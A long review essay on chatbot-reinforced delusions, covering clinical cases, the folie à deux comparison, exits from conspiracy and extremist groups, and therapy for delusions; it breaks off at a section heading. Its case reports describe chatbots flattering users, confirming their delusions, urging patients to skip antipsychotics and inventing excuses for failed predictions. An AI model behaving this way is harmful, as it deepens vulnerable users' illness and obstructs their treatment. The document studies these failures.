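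The man Shah and Morrin described had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He asked ChatGPT what mania was. It replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care, which it called a strength. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to a low dose, along with sleeping tablets, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas receded.

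He then went home with the restriction still in place, now with his consent, and later spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital. He arrived there mildly manic and refused olanzapine again. This time the doctors judged him capable of making the decision and stopped it. Over the next few weeks he improved with group therapy and no antipsychotic. Of the four, he came closest to recovering without medication, but he had already had some weeks of treatment and was no longer taking the drugs that Shah and Morrin consider a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot.

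The team treating the 19-year-old in Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's account did not try to end his contact with the chatbot at all. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he had hardly improved on paliperidone tablets. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He probably seemed resistant to the drug at least partly because he was not taking it.

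After he and his parents agreed, the team replaced the tablets with a monthly injection. They talked about the risk to his health rather than arguing about whether Noah was right. In four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots are language models that tend to agree with their users. He also helped write a safety plan, in which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks, and turn to an in-person support group. After about three months, he held his delusions less firmly and was disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

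Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections, which suggests that the medication was the main cause. His case still offers some hope that a person can recover without giving up chatbots altogether, but they call the account a vignette and give no ratings of his conviction before or after.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, intermittent confusion and bizarre behaviour. Unlike most people in accounts of AI-related delusions, she had hallucinations, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when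 she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

She took olanzapine and, briefly, sedatives. She then had intensive treatment at home, and her manic symptoms were gone within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Even if separation does work better for children, she may not have been as good a candidate for it as she seems, because she was also probably getting over a virus, had been consuming energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorder. Her later depression suggests an illness that would have needed treatment with or without the chatbot.

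### Treating the acute episode

In these cases, doctors treated the mania or psychosis much as they would have without a chatbot involved. They gave antipsychotics, restored sleep, and looked for drugs or physical illness that might have triggered the episode. Each of these steps is urgent. A family that removes the phone and waits for the belief to fade could delay treatment for days while someone with mania hardly sleeps.

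There is still a good argument for restricting the chatbot, even without proof that it caused the delusion. In two of the four cases, the chatbot advised the patient against the drug his doctors had prescribed. If a relative told a manic patient not to take olanzapine, staff would try to limit that relative's influence because it obstructed treatment, whatever had started the mania, and the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT. The possibility of such advice also gives clinicians a reason to ask about chatbots whenever a drug seems not to be working.

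Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban limited their patient's freedom to receive information, which European human rights law protects. They argue that it was justified because he was too unwell to make decisions about using the chatbot, and because the ban was temporary, limited and regularly reviewed. That justification would not cover an adult who lives at home, holds an odd theory and can still weigh up the risks. For such a person, a clinic can do little more than offer a plan like the one the 19-year-old helped to write.

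A review of proposed treatments, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, recommends adding education about chatbots and family support to the usual drugs and therapy. This advice is reasonable, but in the published cases doctors used several interventions at once, so nobody can tell how much the education contributed.

Combining published cases does not yet show how chatbots affect psychosis. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but these are publications, including opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 university students. The actual patient reports often include other causes of psychosis. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), for example, also had a substance-induced psychosis at the time. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that evidence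 of this kind can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Such evidence also cannot establish that removing chatbots cures psychosis.

### "Technological folie à deux"

*Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), is the best-known attempt to connect the old disorder with the new cases. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns among patients in British clinics. In the paper's account, the chatbot's tendency to agree combines with the user's ordinary preference for having their views confirmed, and each side's messages push the other's further. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification and think that in extreme cases it resembles two people sharing a delusion.

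They tested the idea in a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, who opened by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, instructed to adopt one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to openly supportive of paranoia. After each ten-turn conversation, a third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, and accounting for how paranoid each side had already been, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid message from the user (a coefficient of 0.37). The reverse effect was slightly larger (0.45).

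This shows that the loop can occur, at least between two copies of a language model. It provides little evidence about how strongly the loop operates in people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the chatbots were instructed to encourage paranoia, and the simulated user came from the same model as the chatbot, so it may have been unusually likely to agree. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which used logs from real users, is better evidence that users and chatbots influence each other.

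The comparison with folie à deux is a fair description of the conversation. It also draws attention to isolation, which was common among the human pairs and is common among people in spirals. It is a much less reliable guide to treatment.

One difficulty in comparing these cases to shared psychotic disorder is that a chatbot is not a deluded partner. Dohnány and colleagues use a chatbot's "belief" to mean only its capacity to play the role of someone who has beliefs. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects that the comparison still treats the AI as the insane party and loses Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the insanity of the primary and the absurdity of the secondary. According to Sharon, the literature on folie à deux even includes a case involving a dog, but in the standard account one person must be ill first.

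In the hospital cases, the delusion usually started with the user. Ms. A brought the idea about her brother to ChatGPT, pressed it to "unlock" information about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". Shah and Morrin's patient was manic after taking a large quantity of drugs. In Lasègue and Falret's 1877 terms, both users look more like the primary, with the chatbot as the compliant partner. Lasègue and Falret expected separation to cure the secondary, but they gave no reason to think that a primary would recover after losing a sympathetic listener. A primary needs treatment for the illness itself.

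Micky Small fits the secondary's role better, because ChatGPT supplied most of the story about her soulmate. So does Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and whose mathematics grew out of ChatGPT's praise. Both stopped believing while they were still using ChatGPT, Small after a missed meeting and Brooks after a second opinion from Gemini. Their exits look more like successful reality testing than like separation, the classic cure, which should have ended their beliefs if the analogy held.

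Ms. A became delusional after a few nights with ChatGPT, whereas the partners in the cases that Silveira and Seeman reviewed had known each other for between three months and 79 years. Separation from a chatbot is also harder to arrange. Admitting one partner to hospital was enough to keep the human partners apart, but a patient can keep using a chatbot by phone on the ward. Shah and Morrin's patient was still consulting ChatGPT in the emergency department. When he asked why he was in hospital, its reply was that people "without the full context of your inner awakening" might mistake his state for mania. Unless staff ask about the phone, a patient can stay in constant contact with the chatbot that reinforces the delusion. Complete separation may also be unrealistic after discharge for people who need these tools at work, and Ms. A planned to keep using ChatGPT professionally.

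However, a chatbot can be changed in ways that a human partner cannot. The 19-year-old's team could have him clear his chat history and switch off the memory, and OpenAI could replace the model that Ms. A was using. Dohnány and colleagues also note that chatbots give up a position too readily when a user challenges them. A human primary does not, because that person is deluded. A chatbot's retraction is therefore easy to get but unreliable, as Small found when ChatGPT apologised and then returned to its earlier claims.

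Folie à deux therefore offers no precedent for keeping the partner and changing what the partner says. The case reports contain only hints about whether that could work. Ms. A fell ill again despite the stricter model. Shah and Morrin's patient later wrote that he had given the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

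## People who left conspiracy communities and extremist groups

Most people in conspiracy communities and extremist groups are not psychotic, yet many hold false beliefs for years among people who confirm those beliefs every day. Some eventually leave, and researchers have interviewed them, read their memoirs and counted their posts in recovery forums. These exits may be a better guide than shared psychosis to a case like that of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and gave up his theory after getting a second opinion.

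Few believers leave within a short period. In *Out of the rabbit hole* (Nieman Lab, 2024), researchers describe surveying people in Australia and New Zealand repeatedly over six months during the Covid-19 pandemic. For any given conspiracy theory, the vast majority never agreed with it, and for most theories the second-largest group agreed in every survey they answered. Only a small proportion were "apostates", who began as believers and had stopped agreeing by the end. Ticking "agree" takes much less commitment than building a life around a theory, so we may learn little from the survey about the people who are hardest to reach.

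### How the doubt began

Engel, Phadke and Mitra (2023), in *Learning from the Ex-Believers*, interviewed former believers in more than 12 conspiracy theories, whose experiences spanned almost two decades. Some became disillusioned when they noticed inconsistencies in a theory. Others were put off by toxicity and anti-social attitudes in the online spaces where believers met. Rudeness gives people a reason to spend less time with those who keep confirming a theory, even though it isn't evidence against the theory.

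*'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (Matthias, Benn and Harkin, 2025) contains the most detailed accounts. Harkin spent several months in online communities devoted to a flat earth and similar ideas, got to know people who had left, and asked nine of them for interviews. Two refused at once, three agreed and then changed their minds, and four gave interviews in the autumn of 2020.

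All four people who had left said that they had never believed everything. One used to get nervous in arguments, knowing that their case "wasn't good on some level". Matthias and colleagues conclude that every member of these communities has a little doubt, so anyone who wants to help need only find it. Accounts from four people who left cannot show that, because members who stay may have no doubts, and someone who feels foolish about a past belief has a motive to remember doubting it. The accounts agree with the experience of the Human Line Project's founders, who have had most success with people who were already doubting, but the founders' evidence also comes from people who left.

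The doubts grew in different ways. One flat-earther checked the community's citations against the originals and found that its members were quoting selectively. When the community later asked this person to support it with their professional expertise, they refused because that crossed an ethical line, and "tore it apart on a professional level". Another participant discarded arguments one at a time until too few remained to support the belief. Dave, a former believer interviewed for VICE's *What It's Like to Escape the Mindset of a Conspiracy Theorist*, spent years growing frustrated with a community that believed nothing happened by accident. Dave, who is a parent, finally left in disgust at claims that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax.

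The flat-earther and Dave both tolerated a good deal until the theory involved something they knew well or cared about. Before then, they had little need to judge it. The flat-earther could also judge the new claim without trusting any scientist or official, which matters in a community whose members regard scientists as government employees.

*The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) offers a possible explanation for Dave's slower disillusionment. People may join a group partly because its explanations satisfy them, and leave when the explanations stop satisfying them, which the paper calls "explanatory disenchantment". A theory that explains every event as part of a plot can be thrilling at first and tiresome after several years. The paper presents this idea as a suggestion for further research and notes that offline relationships complicate the process.

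### The people they listened to

One of the four people Matthias and colleagues interviewed began to leave after a long conversation with an activist on YouTube. The activist asked believers for the one thing that most convinced them that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and offered to debunk it. The participant had earlier watched a debate between the makers of *Loose Change*, a 9/11 conspiracy film, and two people from *Popular Mechanics* magazine. The debate had little effect because the magazine's side never addressed the points the participant found most convincing, whereas the activist began by asking what those were.

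Ridicule put people off. One participant complained that people who debunked the flat earth "would just laugh at them". Matthias and colleagues recommend respectful, evidence-based replies and warn of a "backfire effect", in which a direct counterargument strengthens the belief. Their interviews don't show this effect. Participants describe debunking that they ignored, found hard to follow or thought irrelevant, and nobody in the quoted passages becomes more certain because of it. The difference matters to a relative, who would have a reason to keep quiet if counterarguments backfired but only loses time if the believer ignores them.

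Interviews with current and former believers in chemtrails, the theory that aircraft spray the public with harmful chemicals, produced similar findings. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) summarises these interviews, from a 2021 study by Xiao, Cheshire and Bruckman. People gave up the theory after coming across opposing accounts by chance, after peers they trusted persuaded them, and because they wanted other people to accept them. A chance discovery may work better than an argument with a relative because nobody is waiting for the believer to concede. James had the same advantage when he recognised his own experience in a newspaper article about Brooks.

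Relatives have had less success. PsyPost's *QAnon casualties* describes research on the families of QAnon followers, who believe the claims of "Q", an anonymous online poster who made a series of predictions about Donald Trump and his enemies. Relatives tried deep conversations, gentle debunking and rules about which subjects to avoid. Some had temporary success with avoiding the subject, and others resigned themselves to losing the relationship. Avoiding the subject may preserve a relationship that the believer will need later, but it does not test the belief.

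In 2019 Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and ReD Associates, a consultancy, sent researchers to interview 42 conspiracy theorists in the United States and Britain. The researchers decided that the danger depended on how much of a person's life the conspiracy had taken over, although they had expected some theories to be more dangerous than others. *Fighting Conspiracy Theories Online at Scale* (2020) concludes that debunking can help people with milder beliefs, while extreme believers "will not consider factual argumentation at all".

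That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because the team interviewed current believers and did not track who later left. The flat-earther who later refuted the community's claims had once been just as closed to persuasion, and told Matthias and colleagues that they would never have watched a debunking video back then, "because they're all liars". Someone who refuses to watch strangers' videos can still be capable of leaving. Experiments in which an AI argues with believers, such as those in *Just the Facts* (2026), also give some reason to doubt that firm conviction always rules out persuasion.

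### When a prophecy fails

Micky Small stopped believing in her soulmate after a second missed meeting, which is the opposite of what a famous psychological theory would predict. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. The messages foretold a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message saying that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shunned publicity were now more convinced than ever and contacted the newspapers themselves.

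Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who gave up a job for a prophecy that failed can relieve this discomfort by admitting the mistake or by explaining the failure away. Festinger and his colleagues argued that committed believers with other believers around them would explain it away, and would then recruit others, because each convert makes the belief seem more likely to be true.

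In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the original book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The group had sought followers for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's leading disciple, had written to editors about the prophecy, and at least one magazine printed both of his letters. Martin had told observers that her job until the flood was to gather initiates. When the flood did not come, the group broke up, and in 1955 she told a magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

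The papers also show that the researchers helped to sustain the belief. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he did not discourage them. When the saucers failed to appear, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wept. Outside, Riecken asked Laughead to help him with his doubts, and Laughead replied that he had cut every bridge and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing. She then revealed the message about the cancelled flood.

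Martin's recovery that night resembles a belief spiral more closely than anything in Festinger's theory does. She had lost confidence, and she regained it when someone she looked up to told her that he still believed. A chatbot can give a user the same encouragement at any hour. When the bench where Small's first meeting was supposed to happen turned out to be missing, ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach. A failed prediction probably ends a belief more easily when nobody the believer trusts is there to defend it.

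Kelly's evidence badly weakens the book as a test of cognitive dissonance, but his claim that the group "quickly abandoned their beliefs" is less secure. In the same magazine, Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which is the kind of reinterpretation Festinger predicted. Martin later went silent about the prophecy, but embarrassment could explain that as well as disbelief. Kelly also accepts that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed.

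Kelly anticipates this objection, arguing that the book's own standard was belief in the specific prophecy. Festinger and his colleagues did not expect the Millerites, who had predicted that Christ would return in 1844, to give up Christianity when he failed to appear. By that standard, the case of Martin's group counts more against the book's prediction than for it.

Studies of other groups also support Kelly, some only partly. He cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who did not start recruiting after a predicted apocalypse failed to happen, though they kept their conviction. A Baha'i group in the 1980s lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a failed prediction, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment suffered. Scholars of religion have nonetheless tended to believe that groups usually survive such failures. Kelly thinks this is partly survivorship bias, since a group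 that collapsed within a month leaves few members to study. He re-examined five groups that an influential 1985 review had listed as survivors. Two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

QAnon is a more recent case. BuzzFeed News spoke to four current and former believers around the time of President Biden's inauguration and after 4 March 2021, when followers had expected Trump to return to office. One woman had largely left. Two men still believed parts of the theory even though its predictions had failed, and a third man was trying to get his wife out. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of relatives' posts about QAnon, includes a composite story in which the believer drops the failed predictions but keeps the worldview behind them.

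These cases suggest that when a prediction fails, people often stop believing it but keep the larger belief if they have other reasons for holding it. Small had believed in past lives before ChatGPT mentioned a soulmate. She could have kept that belief and still left the spiral, because the story ChatGPT had added to it was ruining her life.

### Leaving without a change of mind

Researchers who study terrorism distinguish disengagement, a change in behaviour, from deradicalisation, a change in extremist beliefs. Someone may stop planting bombs because of exhaustion, marriage or prison and still think the cause is just. They also distinguish the push factors that drive people out of a group, such as a cruel leader, from the pull factors that attract them to life outside it, such as a job or a partner.

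*Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism, and found that push factors were more common than pull factors. Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations* lists the main push factors as disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, its leaders, other members and everyday tasks, along with some burnout. Altier and colleagues found that writers blamed these disappointments more often than a loss of faith in the ideology. In many accounts, then, people left the group before they stopped believing in its ideas, or without ever doing so.

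Memoirs may exaggerate the push factors. A former terrorist who describes corrupt leaders gives an explanation that appeals to readers and perhaps to a court, while someone who drifted away after meeting a partner has a less dramatic story. Kenney and Chernov Hwang (2021) studied British and Indonesian Islamist extremists and, according to Peace Science Digest, found pull factors in both groups, including new social networks, education and work. They attribute most departures to disagreements that grew over time rather than to a single event. Autobiographers and support-group members may prefer a story with one decisive moment, which can leave out a long build-up.

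*Becoming an Ex* (1988), by the sociologist and former nun Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, describes how people gradually leave roles such as nun, doctor or spouse. Ebaugh divides this "role exit" into four stages. The person first begins to doubt the role, and then explores alternatives, often by testing what life without it would be like. The third stage is a turning point, which may be a trivial event that gives the person a reason to announce a decision they had nearly made. Finally, they build an identity as an "ex", which includes learning to deal with people who still see them in the old role.

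Ebaugh's stages explain why the same event can lead one person to leave but not another. A missed prediction means more to someone who already has doubts and knows where else to go. But the stages fit almost any exit in retrospect, because anyone who left had a last day and can usually recall an earlier doubt. James, who says he was fully convinced until he read the article about Brooks, does not fit them well. The fourth stage is easier to see in spirals, because James, Small, Brooks and Nicholls all went on to moderate groups for others who had been through one.

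### What former members lose

Believers get a lot from their communities. One person Matthias and colleagues interviewed had never done well at school and said conspiracy theories had made them feel intelligent. Another said a newcomer to a flat-earth live stream could type one of its slogans into the chat and suddenly have "loads of friends". In RNZ's *'I was quite embarrassed'*, the social psychologist Jolanda Jetten calls conspiracy belief an "all-absorbing identity" and says the community makes it harder to leave.

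A believer's romantic partner can also be part of the community. The Jigsaw researchers visited a woman in Montana whom they call Jennifer. She had grown up off the grid and met her first romantic partner, Carl, on an environmental dating website. Carl sent her thumb drives full of conspiracy videos, then moved to Montana to be with her. They now host weekly meetings where people point telescopes at the horizon to check the shape of the earth. The meetings also serve as a self-help group. If Jennifer changed her mind about the flat earth, she could lose her partner and most of her social life.

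Flat-earth communities also punish people who leave. Members had telephoned people's employers, and people who knew the community told one participant that its trolls would pursue anyone who stayed visible. Another participant, who said disappearing was easier than confronting friends, deleted the group from a tablet. After switching it on again six or seven months later, they found 128 missed calls from members. Someone who leaves after boasting of knowing better than people with doctorates must also face the relatives they once looked down on. Mockery from either side makes leaving more humiliating, so it can keep people in a group they no longer fully believe in.

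Some people leave and later go back. The same participant had seen other flat-earthers do this for money or, they guessed, out of loneliness. Engel and colleagues' interviewees described depression, anxiety, distrust and isolation. They said online recovery communities had helped because they found empathy and solidarity among other former believers. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) covers r/QAnonCasualties, a Reddit forum mainly for people close to a believer, and similar groups on other platforms. Most of these groups were small, and their members mostly posted to vent. Moderators worked hard to keep out harassers.

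Russo and colleagues tested whether shutting down a community sends its members towards recovery. They studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist movements. Reddit banned two large manosphere forums, r/Braincels in October 2019 and r/MGTOW in August 2021. The researchers modelled r/exredpill's earlier activity and that of 48 forums with similar users to estimate r/exredpill's activity without the bans, then compared the estimate with its actual activity.

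| Change in r/exredpill after the ban | r/Braincels | r/MGTOW |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | +88.4% | +64.5% |
| People posting for the first time | +174.3% | +31.6% |
| First-time posters who had come from manosphere forums | +94.6% | +22.8% |

Quarantining a forum, which hides it from searches and shows a warning to anyone who enters, had no clear effect. The increases after the bans were large, and Russo and colleagues found no accompanying spike in toxic comments, so the newcomers probably hadn't come just to fight. But people can post in a recovery forum without giving up their beliefs, and earlier research found that bans also drive some users to more radical sites. Banning a community may therefore help people who already have doubts while pushing others deeper, and post counts on r/exredpill can't show how many people are in each group.

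### Relapse and exit programmes

Old habits of thought can persist after someone has left and changed their mind. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) draws on life-history interviews with 89 former American white supremacists. Many described unwanted thoughts, feelings and physical reactions from their old lives, which they often found shameful. Some had briefly slipped back into racist behaviour under stress. The researchers call this "identity residual" and compare it to addiction. Their findings give families a reason not to treat every lapse as proof that a person's change of mind was false.

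Governments and charities run exit programmes to help people through this period. A typical programme offers counselling, help with housing and work, and a mentor who may have left a similar group. It tries to provide the pull factors that someone who has cut off old friends is likely to lack.

The evidence that such programmes work is weak. Few evaluations compare participants with similar people who received no help. Participants often volunteer, so many have already started to leave before the programme begins, and it may contribute little to their later success. Evaluators commonly count new offences, which measures disengagement but not whether the person still believes. Research on leaving has also developed late. *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations* (Windisch, Simi and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers know far more about why people join such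 organisations than about why they leave.

### How a belief spiral differs

Most of the disappointments that drive people out of groups have no equivalent in a conversation with a chatbot. Former terrorists complained about their leaders and comrades, and former conspiracy believers complained about the nastiness of other members. Using ChatGPT involves no rival factions or tedious chores, and its replies are rarely unpleasant. For a user in a spiral, disappointment usually has to come from outside the conversation, as when Small's soulmate failed to appear or the agencies Brooks had written to did not reply.

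Groups also handle doubt differently from chatbots. One former flat-earther said that members who asked the wrong question would be shunned. Shunning can turn a private doubt into a grievance and give the doubter a second reason to leave. A chatbot seldom punishes a question. When Small asked whether her soulmate existed, ChatGPT reassured her with a charming detail, and she had no cause to feel mistreated. Such reassurance may keep a doubter in a spiral longer than hostility would.

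A person's existing knowledge is also less likely to help. The flat-earther who broke with the community could judge its claims using professional knowledge. A chatbot can lead users into subjects they have never studied, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, who needed Gemini to check his mathematics. Even Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who could see his own program fail, needed Brooks's story to conclude that his belief was false.

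The shorter time scale has advantages. Brooks's spiral lasted three weeks, which was too short for him to develop burnout or years of accumulated disagreement, but also too short for him to develop the deep habits that Simi and colleagues describe. Someone who has been absorbed for a month often still has their old friends and job. When they leave, nobody calls their employer, and no friends inside a group stop speaking to them. But someone whose belief collapses in an afternoon has no time to explore alternatives or prepare an explanation for their family, which may partly explain why Brooks's shame was so severe.

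Help from a trusted outsider seems to carry over best to AI-reinforced spirals. In the accounts from conspiracy communities, the outsider took the person's strongest reason seriously and did not laugh, an approach that does not depend on the believer belonging to a group. A substitute for the lost sense of purpose probably matters as much after a spiral as after leaving a group, but it may be harder to find. A man who leaves the manosphere can join a recovery forum with thousands of users, whereas the Human Line groups are far smaller.

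The assistant cannot simply act as the outsider, because it has been the believer's closest ally. Among these cases, it most resembles a leader who takes back a prophecy. Dorothy Martin more or less did that in her 1955 magazine interview, but her group had already broken up, so we can't learn from her retraction whether followers who still believe will accept one.

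## How to talk with someone who holds a fixed belief

A believer may listen to an outsider who takes their reasons seriously, but sooner or later the outsider has to respond to the belief itself. Clinicians have long advised against the natural reply, "that isn't true", partly because it makes people defensive and partly for fear of strengthening the belief. There is better evidence that it makes people defensive than that it strengthens the belief.

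### Why contradiction makes people defensive

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people resist messages that seem to threaten their freedom to decide for themselves, an urge he called reactance. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of appeals to Swiss residents to cut their carbon emissions, describes the theory as a sequence. A person believes they are free to choose, and then something, such as an attempt to persuade them, threatens that freedom. The threat produces reactance, and the person tries to restore their freedom.

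*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how a persuasive message can threaten a person's freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, or to avoid committing to any position. Families can easily overlook that last freedom when they argue. A brother who demands "So do you admit it's nonsense?" leaves no room for being undecided, and someone who is beginning to doubt may need to stay undecided for weeks. People can restore their freedom by arguing back or, as *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes, by disparaging whoever threatened it. A man who decides that his brother is jealous of his discovery protects the belief and gains a reason to ignore whatever his brother says next.

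Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016), in *Resist the negation reflex*, apply the theory to therapy for delusions. They advise therapists to resist an automatic urge to deny what the patient believes, which therapists feel because the delusion threatens their own belief in a stable reality. Acting on the urge provokes reactance and makes the delusion harder to shift, so therapist and patient keep having the same argument. Relatives probably feel the urge more strongly, since a woman whose husband announces that ChatGPT is God has her marriage and savings to worry about too. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether patients do better when their therapists hold back.

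### Whether correction strengthens a belief

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler did much to popularize the "backfire effect" that Matthias and colleagues warned about in their study of flat-earthers. In a 2010 experiment, conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Many people took this to mean that facts were useless or even counterproductive.

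Later experiments mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,000 participants on 52 political issues where they expected people to resist correction. No correction reliably backfired. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research and suggested that unreliable measurement could explain some of the earlier results. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last. Corrections usually make people somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades.

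These participants were ordinary members of the public answering surveys, and few had built their lives around the claim, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about delusions. Many deluded patients could also hardly become more certain. In a British trial of therapy for persecutory delusions, 41 of the 130 patients rated their conviction at 100% before treatment began. If arguing harms such people, it is more likely to damage their trust in whoever argued with them than to strengthen the belief. A relative who has already lost their temper and called the belief ridiculous has probably not made it permanent, but may have to repair the relationship before trying again.

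### What psychiatrists do in a first meeting

Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists at a hospital in Rome as they met 14 newly admitted patients. They found 296 passages about delusions. In 127 the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed and why, and in 52 they asked about the belief's impact, such as the patient's feelings, behaviour or reasons for being in hospital. In the other 117 they questioned whether the belief was true, 76 times by challenging it and 41 times by raising another explanation. By these counts, psychiatrists questioned beliefs more than twice as often as they asked about impact, although the paper's abstract describes questioning as the less common approach.

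Questioning sometimes put patients on the defensive. When a psychiatrist asked one patient whether there was the slightest chance of being wrong, the patient replied, "I am not wrong at all". Another patient believed that worms were eating their organs. When the psychiatrist asked how anyone could survive that, the patient said, "Well, how do I know?" The psychiatrist then asked more gently whether the parents' disbelief might mean that the worms were not real, and the patient answered, "I am decomposing".

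Questions about a belief's impact caused no such disputes and were sometimes more informative. The patient who believed they had worms revealed, when talking about what they did about them, that they were putting hydrochloric acid on their skin, which the staff urgently needed to know. A third patient agreed that the belief grew stronger under stress and said they forgot about it when they were calmer. That gave the psychiatrist something to work on without debating whether the belief was true.

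Zangrilli and colleagues suggest leaving most of the questioning until the patient and psychiatrist have a good relationship. They did not follow the patients afterwards, so they can't show that those who had gentler interviews recovered sooner.

Avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* describes earlier recordings of outpatient appointments in which patients tried to talk about their delusions and psychiatrists evaded them. Patients then raised the subject again at the end of the appointment, when it led to open disagreement. Lakeman (2003), in *Responding to disturbing beliefs*, complains that the adage "Don't argue but don't reinforce" leaves staff short of solutions. Switching topics may avoid reinforcing a delusion, but it can leave the person feeling that nobody is listening, and someone in a belief spiral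 can turn to a chatbot at any hour.

### Cognitive behavioural therapy, step by step

Until the early 1990s, many therapists feared that working directly on a delusion would make it worse. Mehl and colleagues (2015), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, trace this fear to an old assumption that delusions are fundamentally different from normal beliefs and can't be changed by reasoning. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, adapted from a treatment for depression, is based on the view that ordinary reasoning and learning play some part in delusions. For example, a man might be certain that his colleagues are spying on him because they fall silent whenever he enters the break room.

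The therapist begins by building an alliance, a working relationship with agreed goals. The man may not want help with a delusion, but he may want to sleep better or eat lunch without dread. *Delusions Roadmap*, a guide for therapists from the University of North Carolina, suggests spending several sessions on this with a guarded client. It warns that too much early questioning can make people retreat into the delusion, especially if it protects them from a painful belief about themselves.

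The therapist then asks the man when the spying started, what he noticed, how sure he is and what he now does to protect himself. The therapist has to allow that the man may be partly or wholly right, since some employers do monitor their staff.

Together they go through the evidence for and against the belief. The therapist mostly asks questions, so the man weighs the evidence himself and has less reason to feel pushed toward a conclusion. He might remember that a colleague warned him about a mistake last month, which a spy would be unlikely to do. They also look for another explanation, because he still has to account for the silence if nobody is spying. Perhaps people stop talking when anyone comes in.

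Finally, they design a behavioural test and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. For a week, the man sits in the break room and notes whether conversation also stops when other people enter. If it does, the silence was not about him. He may reply that his colleagues noticed the test and acted normally. *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety* (Freeman, 2026) calls such ideas "blocking beliefs". A common one is that the persecutors are waiting to attack later. Freeman and the patient discuss these ideas openly and review the advantages and disadvantages of acting on them.

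Micky Small's two appointments with her soulmate were unintentional tests of this kind. After the first one failed, ChatGPT supplied the blocking belief by telling her the soulmate was not ready.

### How much the therapy helps

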